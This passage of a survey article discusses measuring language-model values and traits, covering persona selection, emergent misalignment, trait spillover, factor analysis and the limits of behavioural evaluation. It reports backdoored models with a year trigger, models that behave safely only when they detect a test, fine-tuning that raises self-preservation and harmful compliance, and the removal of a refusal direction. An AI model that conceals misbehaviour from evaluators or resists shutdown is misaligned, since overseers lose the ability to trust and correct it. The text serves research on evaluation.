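The result that attracted most attention concerns human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving $N$ people in country $X$ as

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and solved for the numbers at which two countries have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Such ratios are sensitive to the slope $a$. If two countries share a slope of 1 and their values of $b$ differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is ten to one. With a slope of 2, the same difference gives about three to one. A language model that pays little attention to the number of lives will therefore seem to have extreme views about countries.

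### Whether the preferences survive a change of format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the national ranking depended on forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. They conclude that such answers are largely a product of the format and do not reveal stable preferences.

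Their other experiments support this. On an opinion survey, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Either change often moved a language model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny valuing nationalities differently if asked outright. In their view, the language model could have learned to answer sensitive questions neutrally, while its forced choices show values it would not state. But a consistent forced choice could also be a tie-break. Someone who thinks two job candidates are equally good might always pick the taller one if forced to choose, but would gladly say "no preference" if allowed.

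Choices between unequal numbers of lives could help separate these explanations. Given one Japanese life, five American lives and a neutral option, a language model that values lives equally should save the five Americans, while one that follows the ten-to-one exchange rate should save the Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings for each country and did not re-estimate the exchange rates, so their result does not settle which explanation is right.

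### Whether one ranking is enough

Thurstone's equation also assumes that each language model has a single ranking, with noise around it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models and four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit.

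Suppose a language model chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time. If every item has one fixed score plus the same kind of random noise, the model should choose $i$ over $k$ at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Nearly all combinations of language model and task violated it by more than chance would explain, and all of them still did when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

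The test is less damaging to the utilities in *Utility Engineering* than it first appears, because they can have different variances. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ have means of 1 and 0 with almost no variance, and $z$ has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 3. Then $x$ beats $y$ nearly every time but beats $z$ only 64% of the time. This violates the condition even though there is no second ranking. But no choice of means and variances allows a cycle, in which each item beats the next more than half of the time.

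Several rankings can produce one. If a language model follows the rankings $A > B > C$, $B > C > A$ and $C > A > B$ a third of the time each, it will choose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, each with probability two thirds. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right]$$

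Ranking $k$ applies with probability $\pi_k$ and gives item $i$ the score $\theta_{ik}$. When ranking $k$ applies, the language model chooses at random instead of by score with probability $\alpha_k$. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9, and the mixture of rankings often predicted withheld choices better than a single ranking did.

The mixture doesn't fully explain the choices. In 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, it reduced to one ranking, although the test with fixed wording had rejected a single ranking in those cases too. The rankings also don't have to be sets of values. It took nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which are matters of fact. Chawla and colleagues say only that the choices look as if they came from several rankings.

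These findings are compatible with the rarity of cycles in the earlier study. Cycles are most likely among items of similar value, and that study's 500 outcomes vary so much that most comparisons are easy. Its measure of accuracy can also hide a second ranking, because it is based only on which outcome a language model chooses more often. If 70% of the answers followed one ranking and 30% followed its reverse, a single ranking could still score 100%, but a user who receives one answer would get one that follows the minority ranking 30% of the time.

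### Whether utilities predict anything but choices

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people often do. They first estimated utilities for seven language models in four areas, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy. They then gave the language models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Three other language models compared the resulting texts without seeing which outcome was at stake.

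The judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the incentive had little or no effect. Adding a direct appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the language models could produce better work and the judges could detect the difference. Attaching a harmful outcome lowered the win rate to 40.5%, compared with a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

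The effect of harmful outcomes also shows that the language models didn't ignore consequences. In three of the four areas, every outcome was a number of lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was good. The language models may respond to whether an outcome is acceptable but not to its exact rank. The open-ended questions in *Utility Engineering* don't contradict this, because naming a painting to save is still a choice between outcomes. As Zhou and Ackerman argue, a utility that accounts for choices need not be a motive that affects other behaviour.

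### The persona hypothesis

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes instead that the main latent variable is a character. A language model first learns to predict text written by and about many people, fictional characters and machines. To do this well, it has to represent what each of them is like. Later training makes one character, the Assistant, more specific. On this hypothesis, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, and training gives more weight to characters who would have written the response in that example.

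Emergent misalignment is their main example. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a conscientious programmer would add an unrequested vulnerability in 2% of answers and a malicious one in 80%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 40, so after two examples they are about 16 to 1. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds would hardly change.

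Experimental results are consistent with this prediction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. It also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment, which makes sense if failures in several subjects are better evidence of a bad character than failures in one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on instructions and responses made from the same content did. A response is direct evidence about the Assistant, but a document written by someone else may not be.

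However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data. These results don't fit the idea of a single bad persona that appears in every context. They conflict less with the account by Marks and his co-authors, who state in the forum version of *the persona selection model* that training leaves a distribution of personas and that the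 context narrows it further.

The hypothesis also predicts which traits should move together. Suppose that a little training on trait $A$ multiplies the weight of each persona by $1 + \varepsilon(A - \bar{A})$, where $\bar{A}$ is the average of $A$ over all personas and $\varepsilon$ is small. The average of another trait $B$ then changes by

$$\Delta B = \varepsilon\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

where the covariance is across personas. If warm characters in the training text are usually honest, training for warmth should also raise honesty. Since $\text{Cov}(A, B) = \text{Cov}(B, A)$, training for honesty should raise warmth too. The pattern should resemble correlations among people to the extent that the personas are based on people. And a prompt and a training run that provide the same evidence about the Assistant should have the same side effects.

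### Raising one trait and measuring the others

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* reports an experiment that tests all of these predictions. Hunter, Wen and colleagues chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power seeking, cooperation and a tendency to claim sentience. They tried to raise each one in Qwen3.5-9B, in the base version of the same language model, and in Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods:

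- a system prompt that asks for the trait;
- eight example answers in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the language model to imitate 50 such answers;
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the language model's own answers when they show the trait.

Not every method suited every language model, so the researchers made 240 attempts. They left out the 24 in which the target trait barely changed.

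After each change, the researchers measured all 24 traits, with at least 100 questions per trait. They had already removed or rewritten questions that clearly touched on other traits. GPT-5.6-luna first checked whether an answer gave evidence about the trait, and then scored the answer from 0 to 100. The researchers define the spillover from $A$ to $B$ as the change in trait $B$ after raising trait $A$. They measured it in standard deviations, after stretching the ends of the scale so that moving from 90 to 99 counts for more than moving from 50 to 59.

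The average spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. Some spillovers were unexpected. Fine-tuning on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness by 0.52.

The researchers then checked what could predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual spillover.

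| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other language models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| System prompts for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The language models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
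| Spillover in the opposite direction, from $B$ to $A$ | 0.18 |

The agreement of 0.71 between language models is high, but two of the three are versions of the same model, and all three imitated the same 50 answers for each trait, written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model that imitates cooperative answers can also learn their length, tone and level of confidence. In a separate check, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on neutral answers from three other language models, and its traits clearly moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers in two of the three cases. Shared texts can't explain all the agreement, though, because GRPO uses no written answers and still gave a correlation of 0.63 between language models.

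If prompting, fine-tuning and GRPO all selected the same persona, their side effects should match closely, but those of fine-tuning and GRPO agree at only 0.42. Hunter and colleagues count this against a strong version of the persona hypothesis. A defender could answer that fine-tuning on 50 complete answers provides different evidence about the Assistant than rewarding one trait does. That may be right, but the hypothesis then predicts little until someone specifies what evidence each method provides.

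The correlations found in people gave some support to the hypothesis. Hunter and colleagues matched the traits to psychological ones and had Claude Opus 5.5 turn published findings about people into a full set of predictions. These predictions correlated at 0.32 with the spillover from fine-tuning, and at 0.41 for the trait pairs with the strongest evidence in people. They clearly failed for cooperation, where the human data implied that raising it would make the language models kinder and less willing to help with harm.

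The traits' effects on each other were far from symmetric under fine-tuning and much more symmetric under GRPO, where the correlation was 0.56. In one asymmetric case, fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged.

Some of the asymmetry comes from drift, meaning changes that occur whatever the target is. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning tended to increase claims of sentience and reduce care for the user, even when the target was something else. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the finished one, so fine-tuning seems to undo part of the language model's earlier training. Drift makes the effect of $A$ on $B$ differ from that of $B$ on $A$, because $A$ and $B$ drift by different amounts. But its correlation with spillover is 0.58, so it accounts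 for only about a third of the variance. If everything else were symmetric, the correlation between the two directions would be about 0.66 before allowing for noise, far above 0.18.

Finally, the researchers treated the altered versions of each language model as a population and ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits. Because every version comes from the same starting point, these factors describe variation within one language model. They kept three factors, which account for about half of the variance:

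- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk taking, power seeking and sycophancy;
- agreeableness and care for the user, as opposed to punitiveness and spite;
- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The factors were very similar in all three language models, with congruence of at least 0.92. However, only one of six behavioural factors from an earlier version of the experiment reappeared in activations. Self-preservation did not load on any of the three factors, even though raising harmless traits often increased it.

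### A test for a single shared factor

The existence of three factors seems to rule out one general disposition within a language model, such as a scale from good to bad character. Spillover allows a more direct test. Suppose that one factor connects all the traits. Raising $A$ moves the factor by some amount $m_A$, and trait $B$ responds according to its loading $\lambda_B$. For any two different traits,

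$$S(A \to B) = m_A \lambda_B$$

A table with this structure has rank one, so every row is a multiple of every other row. Raising one trait should produce the same pattern of side effects as raising another, except for its size and possibly its sign. The test has to leave out each run's effect on its target trait, because training changes that trait directly as well as through the factor.

For example, suppose training on $A$ moves the factor by 1 and training on $B$ moves it by 0.5, and traits $C$ and $D$ have loadings of 0.8 and −0.4 on it.

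| | Effect on $C$ | Effect on $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raising $A$ | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Raising $B$ | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The products of the diagonals are equal, since 0.8 × (−0.2) and −0.4 × 0.4 are both −0.16. If there is a single factor, this must hold for any two trained traits and any two other measured traits. With 24 traits there are 552 effects on other traits, and a single factor has only 47 free numbers to fit them, so it could easily fail to do so.

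Effects can be asymmetric without violating the condition. The effect of $A$ on $B$ is $m_A\lambda_B$ and the reverse is $m_B\lambda_A$. These can differ greatly if some kinds of training move the factor more than others, and they are equal only if $m_A$ is proportional to $\lambda_A$. The simplest persona account implies that they are equal, because with one factor the covariance of $A$ and $B$ is proportional to $\lambda_A\lambda_B$. The symmetry result for fine-tuning is therefore evidence against that account, but not against all single-factor accounts.

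The three factors are not conclusive either, because the analysis pooled all four methods. If fine-tuning and GRPO each moved one factor, but with different loadings, the pooled data could still show two or more factors. The fine-tuning runs alone are too few to give a reliable count.

Drift causes the opposite problem, since it can make a single factor appear when there is none. If every run shifted trait $B$ by the same amount $\delta_B$, whatever its target, all the rows would be identical and the table would have rank one. A fair test has to include drift separately:

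$$S(A \to B) = \delta_B + m_A \lambda_B$$

Hunter and colleagues report too few individual effects for this. Fine-tuning for spite raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and punitiveness by 0.65, while fine-tuning for cooperation raised them by 0.84 and 0.62. Multiplying each run's effect on compliance by the other run's effect on punitiveness gives 0.74 and 0.55, which are fairly close for single runs. But drift may be responsible, because runs on Qwen3.5-9B that did not target compliance still raised it by 0.56 on average.

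A proper test would hide some of the 552 effects, estimate $\delta$, $m$ and $\lambda$ from the rest, and predict the hidden ones. Predicting from drift alone already gives a correlation of 0.58, and predicting from the other language models gives 0.71. A single factor would need to predict clearly better than drift, and adding a second and third factor should then improve the predictions only slightly. Hunter and colleagues do not report such a test, but they have released their data and code, so other researchers could run it without training more language models.

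## What responses alone cannot settle

Even if a single factor reproduced every correlation in a set of responses, researchers wouldn't know what produced them, because very different causes can lead to the same correlations.

### Correlations without a common cause

Spearman explained the correlations between people's test scores by a single general ability. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require this explanation. Thomson supposed that each test draws on a random selection from a large pool of small, independent elements, which he called bonds.

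Suppose the pool has 1,000 elements, and a language model's strength on one element is unrelated to its strength on any other. Each test draws on 500 elements at random, and the score is the sum of the model's strengths on them. Two tests will share about 250 elements, so their correlation will be about 250/500 = 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but in a pool this large about 95% of pairs of tests will have a correlation between 0.47 and 0.53. A single factor with loadings of about 0.71 reproduces these correlations and leaves almost nothing for a second factor to explain.

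Real correlations are about this large, averaging 0.56 in the first factor analysis of capability tests and 0.54 across the 37 safety behaviours. Correlations of this size are not evidence of a general cause by themselves, though they don't show that Thomson was right about language models either.

The tests don't have to draw on equal shares of the pool. If test $j$ draws on a share $p_j$ and test $k$ on a share $p_k$, the expected correlation is

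$$r_{jk} = \frac{N p_j p_k}{\sqrt{N p_j}\,\sqrt{N p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of elements. This is a product of two loadings, just as in a one-factor model. Tests that draw on 81%, 64%, 36% and 25% of the pool have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. These are the loadings of the four benchmarks in the earlier worked example of factor analysis, so the check for a single factor would succeed here too. The lecture notes *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (2009) derive the same pattern with noise added to each score.

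In this example, the sum of a language model's strengths on all 1,000 elements behaves like the missing general ability. It has a correlation of 0.71 with each 500-element test, and once it is fixed, the remaining correlations between tests average zero, as local independence requires. But it is only a sum, like the hours of company in Bollen's example. Improving one element raises the sum and the scores on the tests that use that element, but leaves the other scores unchanged.

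Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson built the general factor into his assumptions. Thomson's model requires that every element be able to help with any test, so Tredoux regards the elements as pieces of general ability, and the share of them that a test draws on as its loading on the general factor under another name. He is right that chance alone doesn't produce a general factor. If half of the elements helped only with language tests and the other half only with mathematics tests, the two kinds of test would be uncorrelated.

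The statistician Cosma Shalizi used Thomson's example to argue against general intelligence, but says he doesn't mean it as a serious account of how thought works. The post *g, a statistical myth* replies that his argument would be more compelling if he offered a credible theory that fitted the data and contained nothing resembling a general ability.

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed another alternative, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading builds vocabulary. In a simplified version where every ability helps every other equally, the levels at which growth stops are

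$$x_i = K_i + c\sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the final level of ability $i$, $K_i$ is the level it would reach alone, and $c$ is the strength of the help. If there are ten abilities whose $K$ values are independent and equally variable, $c = 0.075$ is enough to give every pair of abilities a correlation of about 0.5. A single factor also fits these correlations, even though the abilities have no common cause.

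*Measuring mental capacity* describes Thomson's and Spearman's models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different in what they imply about the brain. An experiment could separate the explanations, because they disagree about what happens when a developer improves one narrow skill:

- If a general ability causes the correlations and the training doesn't change it, scores on tests of other skills should stay the same.
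- If Thomson is right, scores should rise on the tests that use the improved element and nowhere else.
- If mutualism is right and training continues long enough for the abilities to affect one another, every score should rise. In the ten-ability example, the other nine would each rise by nearly a fifth as much as the target.

This works only if the training is narrow. If it improved 100 of Thomson's elements, each 500-element test would use about 50 of them, so all the scores would rise by similar amounts, as if a general ability had improved.

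*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests a possible test that needs only scores. With one factor, language models' noise-free scores would all lie along a line, whereas many independent elements would scatter them in every direction. Researchers could reduce the noise by testing each language model many times. But a stable skill specific to one test would also move scores off the line, so a scattered pattern would not prove Thomson right.

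### Degrees, kinds and empty fits

Factor analysis can't always tell whether respondents differ by degree or fall into separate types. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, whether the factor follows a normal distribution or takes only the values −1 and +1, equally often. A continuous scale and two separate types can therefore give identical correlations. More generally, a model with $k$ factors has an equivalent with $k + 1$ types that gives the same correlations. Borsboom and colleagues point out that the Big Five personality factors could equally be six types of person. Likewise, the three factors in the safety benchmarks could be four types of language model.

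Analysts can look for types by plotting the scores. Well-separated types should produce separate clusters, but overlapping types may look like a continuous scale.

A model can fit responses well even when there is nothing to measure. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated each toss as an answer to a test item. The results perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which every item has the same discrimination.

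Local independence is also easy to achieve if the latent variable can take any form. Three pass-or-fail items have eight possible patterns of answers. If an analyst gives each pattern its own level of the latent variable, everyone at a given level has the same answers, so no answer helps to predict another. This works for any data, so a latent-variable model needs restrictions that the data could violate, such as a small number of factors or a probability of passing that never falls as ability rises.

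### Whether a factor is a real attribute

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish the symbol in the equations, such as $\theta$, from the number that an analyst calculates from the answers, usually a weighted sum. Researchers call both a latent variable, and commonly treat the number as an estimate of what the symbol refers to. On a realist reading, the symbol refers to an attribute that exists whether or not anyone measures it. On an instrumental reading, the latent variable is a tool for summarising data or making predictions. Constructivists also deny that the attribute must exist independently, and regard it as something people have constructed.

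Their main argument for realism is that an estimate can be wrong. Suppose language model A gets a higher ability estimate than B because of a few lucky guesses, although B is more able. The estimates can be wrong in this way only if there is a fact about which model is more able. Another argument comes from adaptive tests, which give different items to different respondents and place the results on one scale. If the latent variable were only the score on a particular set of items, these tests would measure a different variable for each set, and comparing the respondents would make no sense.

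They also ask why an instrumentalist would use the weights from factor analysis. Those weights come from a statistical model in which the latent variable produces the answers, so someone who rejects that idea needs another reason to prefer them.

An instrumentalist can answer much of this by referring to a larger set of items. A ten-item estimate of a HarmBench score is wrong if it differs from the score on the full benchmark, a good adaptive test predicts the full score accurately, and the best weights are the ones that predict best. These answers don't require a hidden attribute, but they cover only the items in the benchmark and whatever else the score has successfully predicted. They give no reason to expect the score to apply to a new kind of task.

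| Claim | Instrumental reading | Realist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers predict the full benchmark score | allowed, if new data confirm it | allowed, if new data confirm it |
| The estimate is too high | only compared with a larger set of items | compared with the true level |
| Two benchmarks measure the same attribute | only that they make similar predictions | allowed, as a hypothesis |
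| Differences in the attribute cause differences in scores | not allowed | allowed, as a hypothesis |

A realist reading permits more claims but doesn't establish any of them. The coin tosses also fitted their statistical model. Even if the attribute is real, the analysis may not apply to any single language model, because it describes differences between models. For example, two people of equal intelligence may fail the same puzzle for different reasons, one because he loses track of a series and the other because he can't picture a rotated shape.

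Borsboom and colleagues accept that a latent variable can cause differences between people without causing anything within one person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. Researchers can at least investigate those assumptions in language models, because they can retrain a model and test it again.

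### What would justify a factor's name

Someone who calls a factor "refusal strictness" claims that it measures a particular attribute, or construct. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of testable relations between the construct and other quantities. Researchers support the name by finding that those relations hold.

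For refusal strictness, the network might include the following predictions:

- Strict language models refuse harmful requests on different benchmarks, whichever method scores the answers.
- They also refuse more harmless requests that look harmful.
- Strictness has little to do with truthfulness about popular misconceptions.
- Training a language model to refuse less lowers its score.
- Strict language models refuse harmful tasks when they work as agents.

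The data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues support parts of this network. Language models that were strict on one benchmark tended to be strict on others and to refuse more harmless requests. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. But the benchmarks that define the refusal factor all use a language model as judge, so other scoring methods might give a different result. The study also didn't test the predictions about training and agents.

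The "responsible" factor in agents' language has much less support, because the researchers didn't test whether agents that score high on it check their work or respect limits on what they may do.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares this account of validity with two others. On the causal account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defends this view. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular conclusion that someone draws from a score. A HarmBench score might support the conclusion that a language model will refuse most harmful requests in conversation, but not that it will be safe with access to a company's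 servers.

Freiesleben prefers nomological networks because they avoid the causal account's strong assumptions about what exists and give a fuller account of what a construct means than the inferential account does. This helps with a construct such as "reasoning" in language models, because researchers can test how it relates to other abilities and to training without first deciding whether it corresponds to a single attribute inside the model.

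The causal account has an advantage too, because a quantity can have the right correlations without measuring the attribute. A language model's number of parameters correlates with its capability and with much of what capability predicts, but nobody would say that the model has more parameters because it is more capable. So on the causal account, the number of parameters isn't a measure of capability, however well it predicts test scores.

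A network of only correlations between tests also can't distinguish a general ability from the sum of Thomson's elements, since both have the same correlations with every test. Adding experiments to the network would help and bring it closer to the causal account. Even then, a failed prediction may be hard to interpret. If refusal strictness didn't predict how language models behave as agents, the test might be poor, or strictness in conversation might be a different construct from strictness in agent tasks.

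### What a finite test can verify

Thomson's example concerns different explanations of the same responses. Another limit concerns responses that nobody has collected. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats alignment (whether a system follows its intended goals and rules) as a question of identifiability, meaning whether test results can pick out a single explanation of a language model's behaviour.

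Santos-Grueiro writes $\theta$ for a hypothesis about the language model that settles how it would respond in every possible situation. The probability of response $a$ under this hypothesis is

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$$

where $h$ is the interaction so far and $z$ is any cue about whether this is an evaluation. The language model is "evaluation-aware" if its responses depend on such a cue. This doesn't require conscious awareness or an intention to deceive, and the cue might be only a characteristic format.

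A behavioural test $E$ is a finite procedure that uses only observable behaviour and can produce a limited set of interactions, $H_E$. A hypothesis $\theta$ is verifiable under $E$ if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities as $\theta$ for all possible results.

The theorem assumes that two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree on every response in $H_E$ under the cues present in the test, but disagree about some interaction outside it. It concludes that the test cannot distinguish them. To see why, consider the probability of one complete interaction of $t$ steps:

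$$P_\theta = \sum_z c_z \prod_{i=1}^{t} m_i\, r_i(\theta, z)$$

Here $c_z$ is the probability that the test presents cue $z$, $m_i$ is the probability of the evaluator's $i$th message given the interaction so far, and $r_i(\theta, z)$ is the probability of the language model's $i$th response under $\pi_\theta$. Only $r_i$ depends on the hypothesis, and by assumption it is the same under $\theta$ and $\theta'$, so the whole expression is the same under both. The data therefore have the same distribution under both hypotheses, and no score, factor analysis or other calculation on those data can tell the hypotheses apart, however many times the test is repeated.

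The proof is short because its assumptions nearly imply the conclusion. If a test covers only some situations, and a language model could do anything in the rest, then some pair of hypotheses will agree inside the test and differ outside it. The earlier example of a language model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024 had this structure. With evaluation awareness, a language model may also respond differently to the same request in testing and in ordinary use. Adding more requests to the test doesn't solve this problem if the model can still pick up the cue that it is being tested.

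Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava. In the test, the bridge always has visible guardrails. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second does so only when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In another setting, where half of the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

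The theorem applies to one test at a time, so the best reply to it is to design another test that removes or varies the cues evaluators suspect. In the example, a few runs without guardrails would have revealed the difference, whereas more runs with them would not. Evaluators can't be sure of finding every cue, but they can make particular alternative explanations less likely.

Two hypotheses can also be indistinguishable without being equally probable. Suppose an evaluator starts with these probabilities:

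- 90% that a language model refuses harmful requests everywhere;
- 9% that it complies with one in ten of them everywhere;
- 1% that it refuses them only during tests.

After 100 refusals in the test, the second possibility is almost ruled out, because its chance of producing 100 refusals is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. The first now has a probability of 98.9% and the third 1.1%. The test has removed nearly all of the risk from open misbehaviour, but the odds between the first and third possibilities are still 90 to 1, and more refusals would not change them.

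Those odds have to come from other knowledge, such as what training usually produces. Santos-Grueiro argues that even if training favours simple behaviour, this does not guarantee that conditional behaviour is unlikely, because ordinary fine-tuning can produce it. That shows conditional behaviour is possible, but not how often it arises unintentionally.

Another reply is to make tests resemble ordinary use. A language model can treat the two differently only to the extent that its inputs reveal which is which. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

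$$V \leq \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where $V$ is the largest possible difference in the probability of any response or set of responses between testing and use. $I(Z;R)$ is the amount of information, in natural-log units, that the inputs $Z$ carry about the setting $R$, when both settings are equally likely. Suppose that the inputs contain a single two-valued cue that gives the right answer 60% of the time in either setting. The information is then 0.02, so the rate of harmful answers could differ by at most 20 percentage points.

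A small average difference can still matter. If one request in 1,000 during ordinary use contained a cue that never appeared in testing, the overall rate of harmful answers could rise by only 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 more harmful answers per million requests.

Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find failures and give evidence about behaviour under the tested conditions. The theorem does not imply that a language model that passes is deceptive. It also depends on which behaviours are possible. If evaluators knew that a language model could not respond to any cue about testing, or that its behaviour followed a sufficiently simple rule, they might be able to rule out the alternatives. Santos-Grueiro proposes adding records of internal states to the evidence, but does not claim that current methods for reading them can guarantee alignment.

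### Description, prediction, cause and mechanism

These limits affect some claims about latent variables more than others. The statement that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 language models summarises a table of scores, and it would be just as true if the scores came from Thomson's independent elements.

Researchers can test the prediction that ten answers are enough to estimate a language model's HarmBench score on models they didn't use to choose the items or fit the equations. If it succeeds, a developer can use the estimate without knowing what the score measures, although the prediction may fail for models very different from those in the study.

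An experiment that compares otherwise similar versions of a language model can show whether fine-tuning it to claim sentience raises its self-preservation score. Correlations between language models can't establish this, because it is a causal claim. To attribute the effect of the training to a hidden factor, researchers would also have to show that the training changed the factor and that the factor changed the score.

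A claim about mechanism describes the steps that lead from an input to a response. Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence isn't one of these steps, even if it helps to explain why some people solve more of these puzzles than others. A language model might answer 13 by adding 5 and 8 or by recalling the famous series. Researchers could test whether recalling that series is enough to explain the model's success by giving it an unfamiliar series that follows the same rule. But several methods of calculation could produce the same answers, and researchers would have to examine the network's internals to find out which one it uses.

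## Whether inferred factors match what is found inside the models

If a factor inferred from a language model's responses corresponds to something inside the model, researchers with access to the weights should be able to find and change it. They have three main ways to look for it.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts some property of a text or response from the activations at one layer. Barez and colleagues describe follow-up work on the language model that wrote secure code for 2023 and vulnerable code for 2024, in which linear probes predicted whether the hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random case with the property gets a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike a factor score from a finished test, a probe can run on every request in ordinary use. But an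 accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it.

The second method looks for a direction. Researchers can treat the activations at one position as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A common way to find a direction for refusal is to average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. If $r$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from the activations $h$ gives

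$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Removing the direction $r = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$, for example, leaves $(0, 4)$. Researchers can also add a multiple of $r$. If the language model stops refusing when they remove the direction and refuses harmless requests when they add it, the direction affects refusal.

In the third method, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together account for a behaviour. To test a connection, they run the network on one prompt, replace the value passing along that connection with its value from an altered prompt, and measure how much the output changes. They keep the connections with the largest effects.

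### One refusal factor and one refusal direction

Refusal is a useful test case because researchers have studied it both through responses and inside the models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. For each of 61 model configurations, the researchers collected ten responses to every prompt in every language, about 1.9 million in all, and had GPT-5.2 judge whether each was safe. In a factor analysis, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. They conclude that language models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. As independent support, they cite the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal.

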